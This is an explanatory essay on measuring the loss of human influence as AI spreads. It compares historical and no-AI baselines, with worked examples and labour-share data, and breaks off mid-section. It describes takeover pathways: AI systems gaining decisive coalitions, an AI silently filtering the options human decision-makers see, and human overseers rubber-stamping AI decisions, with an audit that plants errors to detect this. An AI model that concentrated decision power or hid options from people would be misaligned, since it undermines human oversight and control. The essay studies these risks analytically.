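# Measuring lost human influence: comparison with the past or with a world without AI

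## What it means to measure a loss of human influence

Human influence is the degree to which what people want and do determines the outcomes of large social systems such as the economy, the state and culture. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers who want to know whether it is shrinking choose an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, and compare its present value with another value, the baseline. One familiar indicator is labour's share of national income, the fraction that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital. Most proposals for tracking human influence as AI spreads date from 2025 and 2026. Researchers have given more thought to choosing indicators than to choosing baselines, although a different baseline can double a measured loss or turn it into a gain.

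### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the worry behind much of this work. The term refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states, caused by incremental improvements in AI. The paper contrasts this loss, which doesn't require any AI system to plot, with the abrupt takeover that people usually consider when they discuss AI safety.

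Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve human interests, to the extent that they do, partly because people deliberately control them by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to carry it on, so each has had some reason to keep those people fed and willing. AI that can replace human labour and thought removes this dependence. Deliberate control may then weaken too, since a state that no longer relies on its citizens' work has less reason to heed their votes. Kulveit and colleagues add that a loss of influence in one system can worsen a loss in another, because money buys political influence and politics sets the rules for making money. They argue that the process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they class as an existential catastrophe.

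People can only notice a loss of human influence while it is happening if someone measures it, and Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each system. For the economy, they start with labour's share of output (whether it was stable before AI is disputed). They add AI's share, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, the indicators include the proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AIs have become. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, reasoning that people cannot steer laws they cannot follow, as well as AI's role in courts, policymaking and propaganda, and how much ordinary democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

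Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points". An engineer can check a thermometer against melting ice, but there is no such fixed point for how closely an economy follows what people want. Kulveit and colleagues also do not choose a past or imagined state of the world to compare their indicators with.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, reported that no aggregate index of AI-driven shifts in power yet existed. The index they propose would measure the power that groups involved with AI hold over one another, not the influence of people in general.

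### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' wishes into decisions. In that theory, a decisive coalition is a set of members who get their way whenever they agree, whatever the rest want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any one member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

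A hypothetical committee of five people who decide by majority vote illustrates these measures. Any three who agree can settle a question, so every group of three, four or five members is decisive. There are 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 such coalitions, and each person belongs to 11 of them. The minimal decisive coalitions are the ten groups of three, all made up entirely of people.

Now suppose the organisation gives two of the five seats to AI systems. The voting rule has not changed, so there are still 16 decisive coalitions, and the minimal ones still have three members. But only one of the ten minimal coalitions is now all human, so people can carry a vote without an AI only if all three of them agree. Six of the others contain two people and one AI, and three contain one person and both AIs. If the organisation gives away a third seat, no all-human coalition can decide anything, while the three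 AIs can carry any vote on their own.

Suppose instead that the AIs keep two seats, but the committee, short of time, adopts a rule that one particular AI's recommendation always stands. There are again 16 decisive coalitions, since every group that contains this AI is decisive. But the AI belongs to all 16 and every other member to only 8, so it is worth tracking how the coalitions are distributed among members rather than how many there are. There is now only one minimal coalition, which consists of that AI alone.

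This last committee has reached what Moon and Boudreaux call the end state of the process, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a paper from a nearby field that studies how to combine the beliefs of several agents, uses the traditional word "dictator" for a member who forms a decisive coalition alone. A human autocrat would meet the formal condition just as well as an AI, so we need to consider who is in the coalition as well as its size.

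Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI can bring such changes about. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people hold decision-making roles, and the second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. The committee that gave away its seats experienced both. The third is agenda control, in which people may keep every seat but an AI selects the options they consider. For example, an AI might sift forty proposals and pass three to the five human members, who then vote as before. Counting seats and votes would show no change. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the mechanisms because people would not know about the options the AI had left out.

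Moon and Boudreaux say their measures suit a wide variety of decision-making processes. This seems plausible for a court, a board or a parliament, which have written rules. But people don't vote on the price of bread or on which songs become popular, so for a market or a culture, a researcher would have to infer the coalitions from behaviour, which looks much harder. Boudreaux's own list of warning signs is more practical: how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI's authority covers one task or many.

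### Why adoption is not enough

Several of the indicators above count how much people use AI or how much AI does. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such counts do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone has AI write all of their code, they have not necessarily lost anything important. Many people would call it a gain, since the AI is doing valuable work for them.

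The post recommends interpreting adoption figures with the help of other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job or sector. Formal definitions of power are another possibility, but they can overstate how much power someone has. A person given a remote control for the universe, but not told what the buttons do, would have enormous power under such a definition and very little in practice. Being able to predict what a system will do therefore matters as well as being able to act on it.

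The most usable suggestion concerns rubber-stamping, where a human overseer approves whatever the AI decides. An auditor can plant cases that the overseer ought to flag and see how many get through. A high rate of approval proves little by itself, since the AI may simply be right most of the time, whereas approval of planted errors shows that the human check has stopped working. (A commenter on the post replied that the test would still miss some institutional failures, for instance an overseer who spots the error but keeps quiet for fear of liability.)

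One large study examined how people use AI, rather than how widely they use it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for those that risked distorting users' picture of reality, leaving them with value judgements that were not authentically their own, or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Anthropic reports in its own account of the study that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is rising, and that users tend to rate these conversations well in the moment but poorly when they appear to have acted on them. Asking people whether they feel disempowered, a method the LessWrong post also suggests, may therefore be an unreliable way to measure disempowerment. The study measures a risk to individuals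 in conversation, which is very different from measuring the influence of people in general over an economy or a state.

The objection about adoption also affects the choice of baseline. Some indicators count AI directly, such as its share of widely consumed content. Their value was zero far enough in the past and would be zero today if AI had never spread, so both baselines give the same result. But these indicators are the least informative about whether people have lost anything. Labour's share of income and the effect of elections on policy are closer to influence itself, but they were changing before AI arrived and would have kept changing without it, so the choice of baseline can decide the result.

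### Two baselines and the arithmetic between them

The historical baseline is the indicator's observed value in an earlier year or period. Moon and Boudreaux in effect use one when they recommend that organisations track the composition of decisive coalitions over time, since each new measurement is then compared with earlier ones.

The no-AI baseline is an estimate of the value the indicator would have today if AI had not spread but everything else had continued, including globalization and the growth of finance and bureaucracy. Anyone who uses it has to state what "AI" covers, because a world without chatbots could still have the ranking algorithms that ran social media years earlier. Researchers cannot observe this counterfactual value, so they have to estimate it, for example by extending older trends or by building a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of comparison units.

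Political scientists have long compared the world with something that never happened. In a review of theories of power, Kim and colleagues cite Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. What B would otherwise do is the counterfactual baseline.

With an indicator on which higher values mean more human influence, three differences follow. Total loss is the historical baseline minus the present value. AI-attributable loss is the no-AI baseline minus the present value. Background loss, the part that would have happened anyway, is the historical baseline minus the no-AI baseline. If H is the historical baseline, N the no-AI baseline and P the present value, then

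H − P = (H − N) + (N − P)

or, in words, total loss = background loss + AI-attributable loss. This is bare arithmetic: N appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels. Either part can be negative, and a negative loss is a gain.

Three invented cases, on an invented scale from 0 to 100, show how far the two comparisons can diverge.

| Invented case | Past (H) | No-AI (N) | Now (P) | Total loss | Background loss | AI-attributable loss |
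|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 60 | 54 | 50 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| (b) | 60 | 47 | 50 | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| (c) | 60 | 65 | 60 | 0 | −5 | 5 |

In case (a), both comparisons show a loss, but of different sizes. An analyst who compares the present with the past reports a loss of ten points, though AI caused only four of them. A reader who attributes all ten to AI will expect too much from rules about AI.

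In case (b), the indicator also fell from 60 to 50. Without AI it would have fallen to 47, so AI raised human influence by three points, perhaps because it helped ordinary people understand bills and contest official decisions. Restricting AI in this case would reduce human influence further. But an analyst who reports only the three-point gain leaves out that people have ten points less influence than before.

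In case (c), people would have gained influence, say through wider schooling or political reform, but AI prevented it. A comparison with the past shows no loss, because they have exactly as much influence as before. Whether a prevented gain should count as a loss is partly a question of values.

The identity holds for any value of N, so it cannot help anyone find the correct one. An error in estimating N shifts the same number of points between AI's part and the background loss, leaving the total unchanged. If the true no-AI value in case (a) were 52 rather than 54, AI's part would fall from four points to two and the background loss would rise from six to eight.

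Few authors argue explicitly for a baseline, so their positions must mostly be inferred from what they measure. Some compare the present with the past, on the grounds that lost influence matters whatever caused the loss and that a past value, unlike an imagined one, can be observed. Others prefer to compare the present with a world without AI, on the grounds that only this comparison isolates what AI has done, and therefore what a change in the use of AI might undo. A study can also report both comparisons, along with the background loss, which is the difference between them. This gives a more complicated answer but lets readers tell case (a) from case (b).

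## The case for comparing with the past

Comparing an indicator with its value in an earlier year requires two measurements and a subtraction. If labour's share of income was 62 per cent then and is 59 per cent now, it has fallen by three percentage points, and nobody has to estimate what would have happened without AI. A no-AI baseline always has to be modelled, and two careful researchers can build different models. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, sees a similar advantage in the philosophical theory of harm that compares people with their own past, although he goes on to reject that theory. Counterfactuals have caused problems in many areas of philosophy, and a theory that doesn't use them may avoid those problems.

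This advantage exists only if someone took the earlier measurement. Official statistics on wages and employment go back decades, but few organisations could say how often their staff overrode a computer's recommendation in 2015. For many newer indicators, the earliest baseline will date from after AI began to spread.

Other people can also repeat a comparison with the past. A voter who doubts that labour's share of income has fallen can look up both figures, though she should ask why the analyst chose that base year. To check a no-AI baseline, she would need the data, the model and enough statistics to judge whether the model is sound. Being able to check matters more for human influence than for most things economists measure, because a public that has to rely on experts to tell it how much influence it has lost will find it hard to object.

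### How much influence is left

Some losses of influence may be impossible to reverse. Moon and Boudreaux cite theories that once human decision-making has eroded past a certain threshold, people may lack the skills, institutions or political standing to reclaim it. They advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, and policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in fields such as military applications and critical infrastructure. Both recommendations concern how much influence people still have, regardless of what caused the loss. This supports measuring total loss, though Moon and Boudreaux don't present it as an argument about baselines.

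Suppose the threshold is 40 on an invented scale from 0 to 100. In one country, human influence has fallen from 60 to 42, and without AI it would have fallen to 45. In another, it has fallen from 80 to 62, entirely because of AI. AI caused 3 points of the loss in the first country and 18 in the second, so an analyst who looked only at those figures would worry about the second, even though the first is only two points above the threshold.

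The danger in the first country comes from influence being at 42, and would be just as great if it had never reached 60. An earlier year is still a useful comparison because nobody knows where the threshold lies. If people could still vote out a government or reverse a bad policy in 1995, then the influence they had that year was enough to do so.

The cause of a loss may also affect how easily people can reverse it. A ministry that has taken over decisions from citizens still needs staff and taxpayers, so those people have some power over it. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that AI removes this kind of dependence. Two countries with the same level of human influence might therefore be at different distances from the point of no return.

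### Being worse off than before

Philosophers of harm disagree over a very similar choice of baseline. On the temporal account, a person is harmed if and only if they are worse off than they were before. The counterfactual account compares how well off they are with how well off they would have been if some event had not happened. Most philosophers of harm favour some version of the counterfactual account.

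Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the comparison with the past by separating whether someone has suffered harm from whether someone or something has harmed them. In one of her cases, Freddie's well-being stands at 100 until Ginger gives her a potion that lowers it to 1 for the rest of her life. Without the potion, it would have dropped to 1 naturally. Freddie is therefore 99 points worse off than she was before, but no worse off than she would have been without the potion. Unruh holds that Freddie suffers just as much harm as she would if her well-being had dropped only because of the potion, but that the extent of Ginger's responsibility differs.

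The law has met real cases of this kind. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, discusses a Wisconsin case in which two separately started fires joined and burned down a house, though either would have been enough alone. The owner would have lost the house without the first fire, and also without the second, but he plainly lost a house. By the same reasoning, if AI takes over decisions that a growing bureaucracy would otherwise have taken over, people have still lost those decisions. (Unruh and Perry are writing about harm to individuals. Extending their arguments to the influence of a whole population is an inference.)

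Unruh does not think the temporal comparison is enough by itself. A patient born with a painful condition has never been better off, so comparing with the past shows no harm, which seems wrong. She proposes a hybrid account, on which someone suffers harm if they are badly off or have less well-being than before. For human influence, this would mean setting a fixed minimum alongside the historical baseline. Otherwise, a group that had almost no say in the base year could go on having almost none without the indicator showing a problem.

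### Declines that AI did not cause

Immerman objects to the temporal comparison with the example of a patient whose disease is making him feel worse and worse. A treatment slows his decline but doesn't stop it. If we compare his condition before and after the treatment, the treatment appears to have harmed him. Immerman concludes that a good baseline has to hold external factors constant, which is why medical researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones. An analyst who blames AI for every fall in human influence since 2022 likewise fails to account for other causes.

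Unruh discusses a nearly identical case and distinguishes suffering harm from being harmed by someone. In her view, the patient has suffered harm because he is worse off than before, but it does not follow that the doctor harmed him. Immerman says that he is writing about harming, so the two disagree less than they seem to. A comparison with the past can establish that people have lost influence, as long as the analyst does not say who or what is responsible.

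I think that answer is sound but insufficient for policy, because a government considering restrictions on AI needs to know what AI did. Perry makes a similar division, arguing that we should define harm by comparison with the past but that courts should often set compensation by asking what would have happened without the wrong. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, instead includes causation in the definition, so that an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. Zhou relies on common-sense judgements about causes, which are adequate for a case like a broken nose, but nobody has reliable common sense about what changed labour's share of income.

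### Gains that never came

The standard counterexample to the temporal account is a harm that only prevents an improvement. In Perry's version, taken from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, a kidnapper detains a model and so keeps her out of a beauty pageant in which she would have won a million dollars. She is no worse off than she was the day before, yet Feinberg holds that the kidnapper has harmed her. He says the same of a negligent doctor who improves a patient's condition, but by less than she should have. Comparison with the past can therefore miss a forgone gain whether a person's condition stays the same or improves.

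Unruh replies to a milder case, in which Ann stops Bob from buying what would have been a winning lottery ticket. She thinks Bob has missed out on a benefit rather than suffered harm, and that we are bothered because Ann actively got in his way. To support this, she changes the story so that Ann persuades Bob, a regular player, to put the money into his pension instead. Bob still misses out on the winnings, but few people would say he had suffered harm.

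The reply is weaker when the gain was already due. Unruh considers a potion that would have improved Dora's athletic ability if someone had not given her a second potion that cancelled it. She says the verdict depends on whether the prospect of a future gain already counts towards present well-being. The same difficulty arises when a parliament has passed a reform giving citizens more say over some decisions but has not yet put it into force. If officials then hand those decisions to an AI, the indicator does not change. Citizens would want to know about this whether or not we call it a harm, but a comparison with the past would not reveal it.

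### Jobs since ChatGPT

The best-known comparison of AI's early years with the past concerns jobs. In an October 2025 study for the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee examined whether the proportion of American workers in each occupation had changed unusually fast since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. According to Friedman's *AI and jobs*, they built a dissimilarity index from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind official US employment figures.

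A dissimilarity index in its standard form is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share:

D = ½ Σ |share now − share at the start|

In an invented economy, 50 per cent of workers are clerks, 30 per cent are nurses and 20 per cent are builders. Some years later the shares are 45, 32 and 23. They have changed by 5, 2 and 3 points, which add up to 10. D is half of this total, or 5, because every point one occupation loses is gained by another and so is counted twice. This means that 5 per cent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

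The team also measured how the mix of occupations changed after the arrival of computers and of the internet. Its own summary for Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, reports that the mix has changed marginally faster in the ChatGPT era than in those earlier waves, but that the faster change began before ChatGPT's launch, so AI may not be the main cause. According to a second-hand summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, the mix shifted by about 7 percentage points from 1996 to 2002, and the recent change is about one point higher than in the internet era, presumably at the same stage. The team also found that the proportions of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and that exposure had not risen among the unemployed.

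These results cover the 33 months to August 2025. A Russian news report from September 2026, *ИИ пока не изменил рынок труда США* ("AI has not yet changed the US labour market"), still gives the 33-month result. It notes that the researchers regard the result as a snapshot rather than a forecast, and that exposure measures which tasks AI could affect, not which jobs employers will automate. The team's summary adds that the method would detect a large effect but might miss a small one.

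Any small, early loss may be among younger workers. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), a Greek news report on research that runs to the middle of 2026, puts the employment gap for young workers in the more exposed occupations at 19 per cent. The researchers compared these workers' relative position with two past dates, November 2022 and before the pandemic. It was roughly the same at both, so the later fall has taken them below both levels and is not just a pandemic distortion unwinding. The researchers call their results descriptive. The gap narrows when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread.

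The occupational mix is a poor measure of human influence. A loan officer who used to judge applications and now approves whatever an AI recommends has lost influence but still has the same occupation. Friedman argues that tools like the Yale index cannot detect how AI has changed work, and Revelio Labs (2026), a company that sells workforce data, reports that most of the recent change in what people do at work happened within occupations rather than between them.

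### Levels and speeds

The Yale team compared how fast the mix is changing now with how fast it changed in earlier waves. A comparison of levels would instead set an indicator's present value against its value in, say, 1996. These two ways of comparing with the past can give opposite impressions.

Suppose an indicator of human influence stands at 60, the danger threshold is 40, and the indicator has long been falling by half a point a year. It will reach the threshold in forty years. An analyst who compares speeds will find nothing unusual during that time, while one who compares levels will see the loss mount. Now suppose the fall quadruples to two points a year. After a year the level has dropped only to 58, which looks like a small change, but the analyst who compares speeds can see that falling from 60 to 40 would now take ten years instead of forty.

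Comparing speeds also gives some evidence about causes. If earlier waves show how fast jobs change in ordinary times, then much faster change since 2022 would suggest that something new was at work. This uses the earlier waves as a crude no-AI baseline, so the result depends on which of them the analyst chooses. Change since ChatGPT looks slightly fast beside the computer and internet eras, but The Guardian's *US jobs market yet to be seriously disrupted by AI* cites the Yale report's description of it as "sluggish" compared with the 1940s and 1950s. A familiar speed is not always reassuring, because if computers and the internet reduced people's influence, a further loss at the same rate would add to the earlier one.

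### What the dashboards compare with

Several websites now track AI's effects on work and society, but few discuss what they compare the present with. *Tracking AI Influence*, whose theme is gradual disempowerment, gathers indicators of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems, but its introduction does not name a baseline. This hardly matters for counts of AI's own activity, which start from about zero.

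One personal dashboard, *AI Labor Research*, explicitly compares the present with the past. It puts labour's share of American output at 59.4 per cent and classifies workers' position as normal because the historical range is 54 to 62 per cent. A range is harder to cherry-pick than a single year, but it can hide a large fall, since the share could drop from 62 to 55 per cent and still count as normal.

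Revelio Labs reports that demand for new employees in the occupations most vulnerable to AI has fallen by 36 per cent since November 2022, compared with the least exposed ones. This goes some way beyond a simple before-and-after comparison because it also compares one group of occupations with another.

Surveys can create a historical baseline for things that official statistics miss. Jackson, in *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, describes an international survey, repeated every two months, that covers whether employers expect workers to use AI, whether people turn to it for personal advice and how far they trust it. When asked directly whether they trusted AI more than their elected representatives, only 29 per cent of respondents said no. Without an answer from before chatbots, we cannot tell how much of this reflects new trust in AI and how much reflects old distrust of politicians,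 but later rounds will show whether the figure is changing. Jackson says that nobody knows whether AI will change society obviously, as with a sudden surge in productivity, or through imperceptible shifts that are hard to attribute to it. Because such shifts are possible, it makes sense to record changes before their causes are settled.

Other trackers do not use the past. The anonymous AI Control Tracker's *Tracking AI Control Progression* places twelve AI systems on a six-stage scale that runs from our current dependence on AI to its complete dominance. Because the scale begins with the present, it leaves out any influence that people had already lost. CAIS's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) presents a tool that estimates the wages lost in each American state by combining the number of job cuts attributed to AI with average salaries. A company that attributes a cut to AI is making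 a claim about what it would otherwise have done, which earlier payroll figures cannot confirm.

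## The case for comparing with a world without AI

If AI has cut labour's share of income by two points, the share is two points lower than it would have been without AI. Comparing it with an earlier measurement cannot establish this, because trade, tax law and much else changed in the meantime. Anyone who blames AI for a loss of human influence, or credits it with a gain, therefore relies on a no-AI baseline, even if they have never tried to estimate one. An explicit estimate may be wrong, but other people can check it.

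The difference matters most to a government deciding what to do. In a hypothetical country, labour's share of income fell from 62 per cent in 2000 to 56 per cent today, but would now be 57 per cent without AI. A law to cancel every effect of AI would restore at most one of the six lost points. It might restore less, because firms that closed do not reopen and people take years to relearn skills they stopped practising. To recover the other five, the government would have to change something else, such as trade policy or labour law.

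Influence is harder to replace than income. A government can tax capital and pay the proceeds to workers, whatever lowered their wages. But if a council has let an AI system decide which residents' complaints reach its members, paying the residents won't get their complaints heard. Someone has to change the procedure, and to do that they need to know that the procedure was the cause.

Assigning responsibility also depends on comparing with a world without AI. In negligence cases, courts commonly ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. An AI developer could fairly object to being blamed for a decline in trade unions that began in the 1950s. But this comparison can't be used to divide blame among developers, because it removes all of them at once. If one company had never existed, its competitors might have sold much the same product, so its contribution could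 be close to zero even where the combined effect of AI is large.

### The counterfactual account of harm

The counterfactual account of harm, the main rival of the temporal account, applies this kind of comparison to a single person. The size of the harm is the difference:

harm = well-being without the event − well-being with the event

If we replace well-being with an indicator of human influence, and the event with the spread of AI, the right-hand side becomes N − P, the loss attributable to AI. In the two cases that cause problems for a comparison with the past, the account implies, as expected, that the treatment that slows a patient's decline has not harmed him and that the kidnapper has harmed the model.

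David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) offers an influential way to interpret "would have been". Roughly, we consider the possible world that most resembles ours except that the event does not happen, and ask what is true there. A no-AI baseline therefore keeps globalization going, because a world that lacked AI and had also reversed forty years of trade would differ from ours more than it needs to. The baseline also includes whatever would have taken AI's place. Investors would have put the money for data centres into something else, and the engineers would have built other things, perhaps other software with effects of its own.

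Ben Bradley raises a difficulty in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that matters for policy. In his example, Batman buys a set of golf clubs to give to Robin, then decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs, so the counterfactual account of harm implies that Batman harmed him, which few people would accept. But Robin is no worse off than if Batman had never bought the clubs, so on this account, whether Batman harmed him depends on which alternative we compare with.

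Comparing with a world without AI isolates AI's effect, but only some versions of the comparison show what a particular AI policy could achieve. Suppose an indicator of human influence stands at 50 with AI, would stand at 47 without it, and would have reached 56 with the same technology under stricter rules. People have gained three points compared with having no AI, and lost six compared with having better rules. A legislature that can regulate AI but cannot abolish it needs the second figure, which an ordinary no-AI baseline does not supply.

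Over several generations, the account faces what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A technology that changes how people work and meet also changes which people are born, and someone who exists only because of AI would not have been better off without it. An indicator such as labour's share of income avoids this problem because it describes a population, regardless of who belongs to it.

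### Was labour's share stable before AI?

If human influence had been steady before AI and would have stayed so without it, the past and a world without AI would give the same baseline, and analysts could use whichever is easier to measure. A claim by Kulveit and colleagues lends some support to this assumption. They write that the share of American GDP paid to labour has stayed "remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century", and they link this to the "stylized facts" of Nicholas Kaldor, an economist who in 1961 listed regularities that a theory of growth should explain.

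The data they cite do not cover a century. They come from the Penn World Table, a collection of national accounts that economists use to compare countries, and its American series begins in 1950. The following values are from the current edition, as published in FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* (2026). (FRED is the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.)

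| Year | Labour's share of US GDP, per cent |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 62.8 |
| 1970 | 64.9 |
| 1990 | 61.5 |
| 2001 | 64.0 |
| 2010 | 58.6 |
| 2019 | 59.2 |
| 2020 | 60.6 |
| 2022 | 57.6 |
| 2023 | 56.8 |

"Around 60 per cent" is a fair description up to 2019, since every annual value until then lies between 58.6 and 64.9. But a few points of GDP are a lot of money. The fall of 5.5 points between 2001 and 2010 came to roughly $800 billion a year in an economy of about $15 trillion. It is also large beside any effect that AI could have had so far. Labour's share dropped by almost three points between 2020 and 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that period. A further 0.8 points went in 2023. If the share would otherwise have stayed at its 2022 level, AI released since then took at most those 0.8 points by 2023. (If it would have recovered after the pandemic, AI's part could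 be larger.)

The official quarterly series shows a steeper fall, but its level is not comparable with the Penn figures because it covers nonfarm business, which leaves out government as well as farms. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, puts the share at 65 per cent in the early 1950s. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it was 53.0 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

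FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) presents the same series as an index in which 2017 is 100 and the latest quarter is 93.7. The share in 2017 was therefore about 53.0 ÷ 0.937, or 56.5 per cent. Of the twelve points lost since the early 1950s, about eight and a half had been lost by 2017, the year researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models. An analyst who compared the present with 1950 and attributed the difference to AI would be badly wrong.

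Even the observed values change after publication. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the second-quarter share at 52.8 per cent, a record low at the time. The revised index value of 94.4 implies a share of about 53.4 per cent, so 53.0 per cent could be a new record low two months later. This 0.6-point revision is three-quarters as large as the change in the Penn series from 2022 to 2023.

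Economists also disagree about how much of the long decline is real. A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her van and tools, and statisticians have to guess the split. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), attributed about a third of the fall in the headline measure to the official method of splitting this income.

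*Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), by Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng, finds that a change in national accounting explains the entire decline in labour's share. National accounts used to treat spending on software and research as a running cost. They now treat it as investment, which raises measured output, and count the addition as income to capital. If this finding is right, Kaldor's regularity, a stable labour share, still holds under the old accounting, and the remaining dispute is whether the return on software and research should count as capital income. The fall in labour's share is therefore weaker evidence of a background loss than the official series suggests, though it is hardly evidence that there was none.

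### Globalization

Elsby and colleagues identified American firms' moving labour-intensive production abroad as a leading candidate to explain the part of the decline they thought was real. Such moves shift influence as well as income. An employer that can move a factory can refuse demands it would once have had to meet, while most workers cannot follow the factory. In *Uneasy Terrain* (2000), a study of American union campaigns, Kate Bronfenbrenner found that more than half of employers threatened to close all or part of the plant. Unions won fewer elections where employers made such threats, even though many of these employers never moved.

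Governments face a similar threat from companies that can relocate, and trade agreements rule out some policies that voters may later want. Dani Rodrik argues in *The Globalization Paradox* (2011) that a country can have any two of deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics, but not all three.

Union membership is a reasonable indicator of workers' bargaining power. Official figures show that 20.1 per cent of American wage and salary workers belonged to a union in 1983, and 9.9 per cent in 2024. It is less clear how much of this fall was caused by globalization. Membership as a share of the workforce peaked in the 1950s, long before the surge of imports from China. Canada is at least as open to trade, yet unions still represent close to 30 per cent of its employees, so American labour law and employers' resistance probably caused much of the fall. Trade affects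 manufacturing jobs more directly, but even there, *The China Syndrome* (David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, 2013) estimated that Chinese imports explained only about a quarter of the decline from 1990 to 2007.

An analyst building a no-AI baseline needs to estimate how membership would have changed without AI, which doesn't require settling this dispute completely. The relative contributions of trade and law matter if one of these causes was about to change, for instance because imports from China had stopped growing.

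Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage when employers can use AI instead of union members. American factory workers had already lost leverage in the same way, because employers could hire workers overseas instead.

### Financialization

Financialization is the growing role of financial markets, firms and motives in an economy. *Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2000), by William Lazonick and Mary O'Sullivan, describes how it changed large American corporations. These companies had tended to keep their earnings and reinvest them, partly in their own workforce. From the 1980s they increasingly cut staff and distributed the money to shareholders. An executive whose pay depends on the share price has a strong reason to listen to investors, and less reason to listen to employees or the town around the plant. A large financial sector can also spend heavily on lobbying, and governments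 fear the collapse of a big bank.

Finance's share of profits is the best-known indicator. Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, writes in *The Quiet Coup* (2009) that the American financial sector never earned more than 16 per cent of domestic corporate profits between 1973 and 1985, but its share reached 41 per cent in the 2000s. Robin Greenwood and David Scharfstein report in *The Growth of Finance* (2013) that the sector grew from 2.8 per cent of GDP in 1950 to 8.3 per cent in 2006.

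Finance's share of profits then collapsed in the 2008 crisis and has since stayed below its peak. If it had kept rising in a straight line from its 1985 to mid-2000s trend, it would exceed 60 per cent by now. The existence of a trend before AI therefore does not show that it would have continued.

People also dispute whether the growth of finance took influence from anyone. Thomas Philippon, in *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (2015), found that the cost of financial services had stayed close to 2 per cent of assets for about 130 years. On his figures, the industry's income grew because it handled more assets, including ordinary people's mortgages and pensions. A worker with a pension is a shareholder too, although a fund manager usually casts her votes. The profit figures cannot settle the dispute, because they measure how much finance earns and not whose wishes companies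 follow.

### Bureaucratic growth

Legislatures often pass laws in general terms and leave agencies to write the detailed rules. Voters can remove a legislator but not the official who drafted a rule. As the rules multiply, ordinary people depend more on specialists to find out what they are allowed to do. The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules of American federal agencies, grew from fewer than 10,000 pages in 1950 to more than 180,000 by the late 2010s.

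This growth in page counts complicates the proposal by Kulveit and colleagues to track the complexity of legislation. Page counts measure length rather than complexity, but if complexity grew even a fraction as fast, a comparison with 1950 would show a large loss of human influence that AI did not cause.

Companies have also become more bureaucratic. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives this example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He says everyone sees it happening, but it happens anyway because people find it so hard to coordinate against it.

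The volume of regulation is nonetheless a crude measure of lost influence. A page that limits a factory's emissions may give its neighbours more control over their lives, and many rules exist because voters wanted cleaner air or safer cars. Since 1946, American agencies have also had to publish most proposed rules and consider comments from the public. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than thirty rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that only comments from business influenced the final rules. The data run from 1994 to 2001, too short a period to show whether this bias was growing.

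### Whose preferences become policy

A more direct indicator is whether governments do what most people want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, recorded which interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

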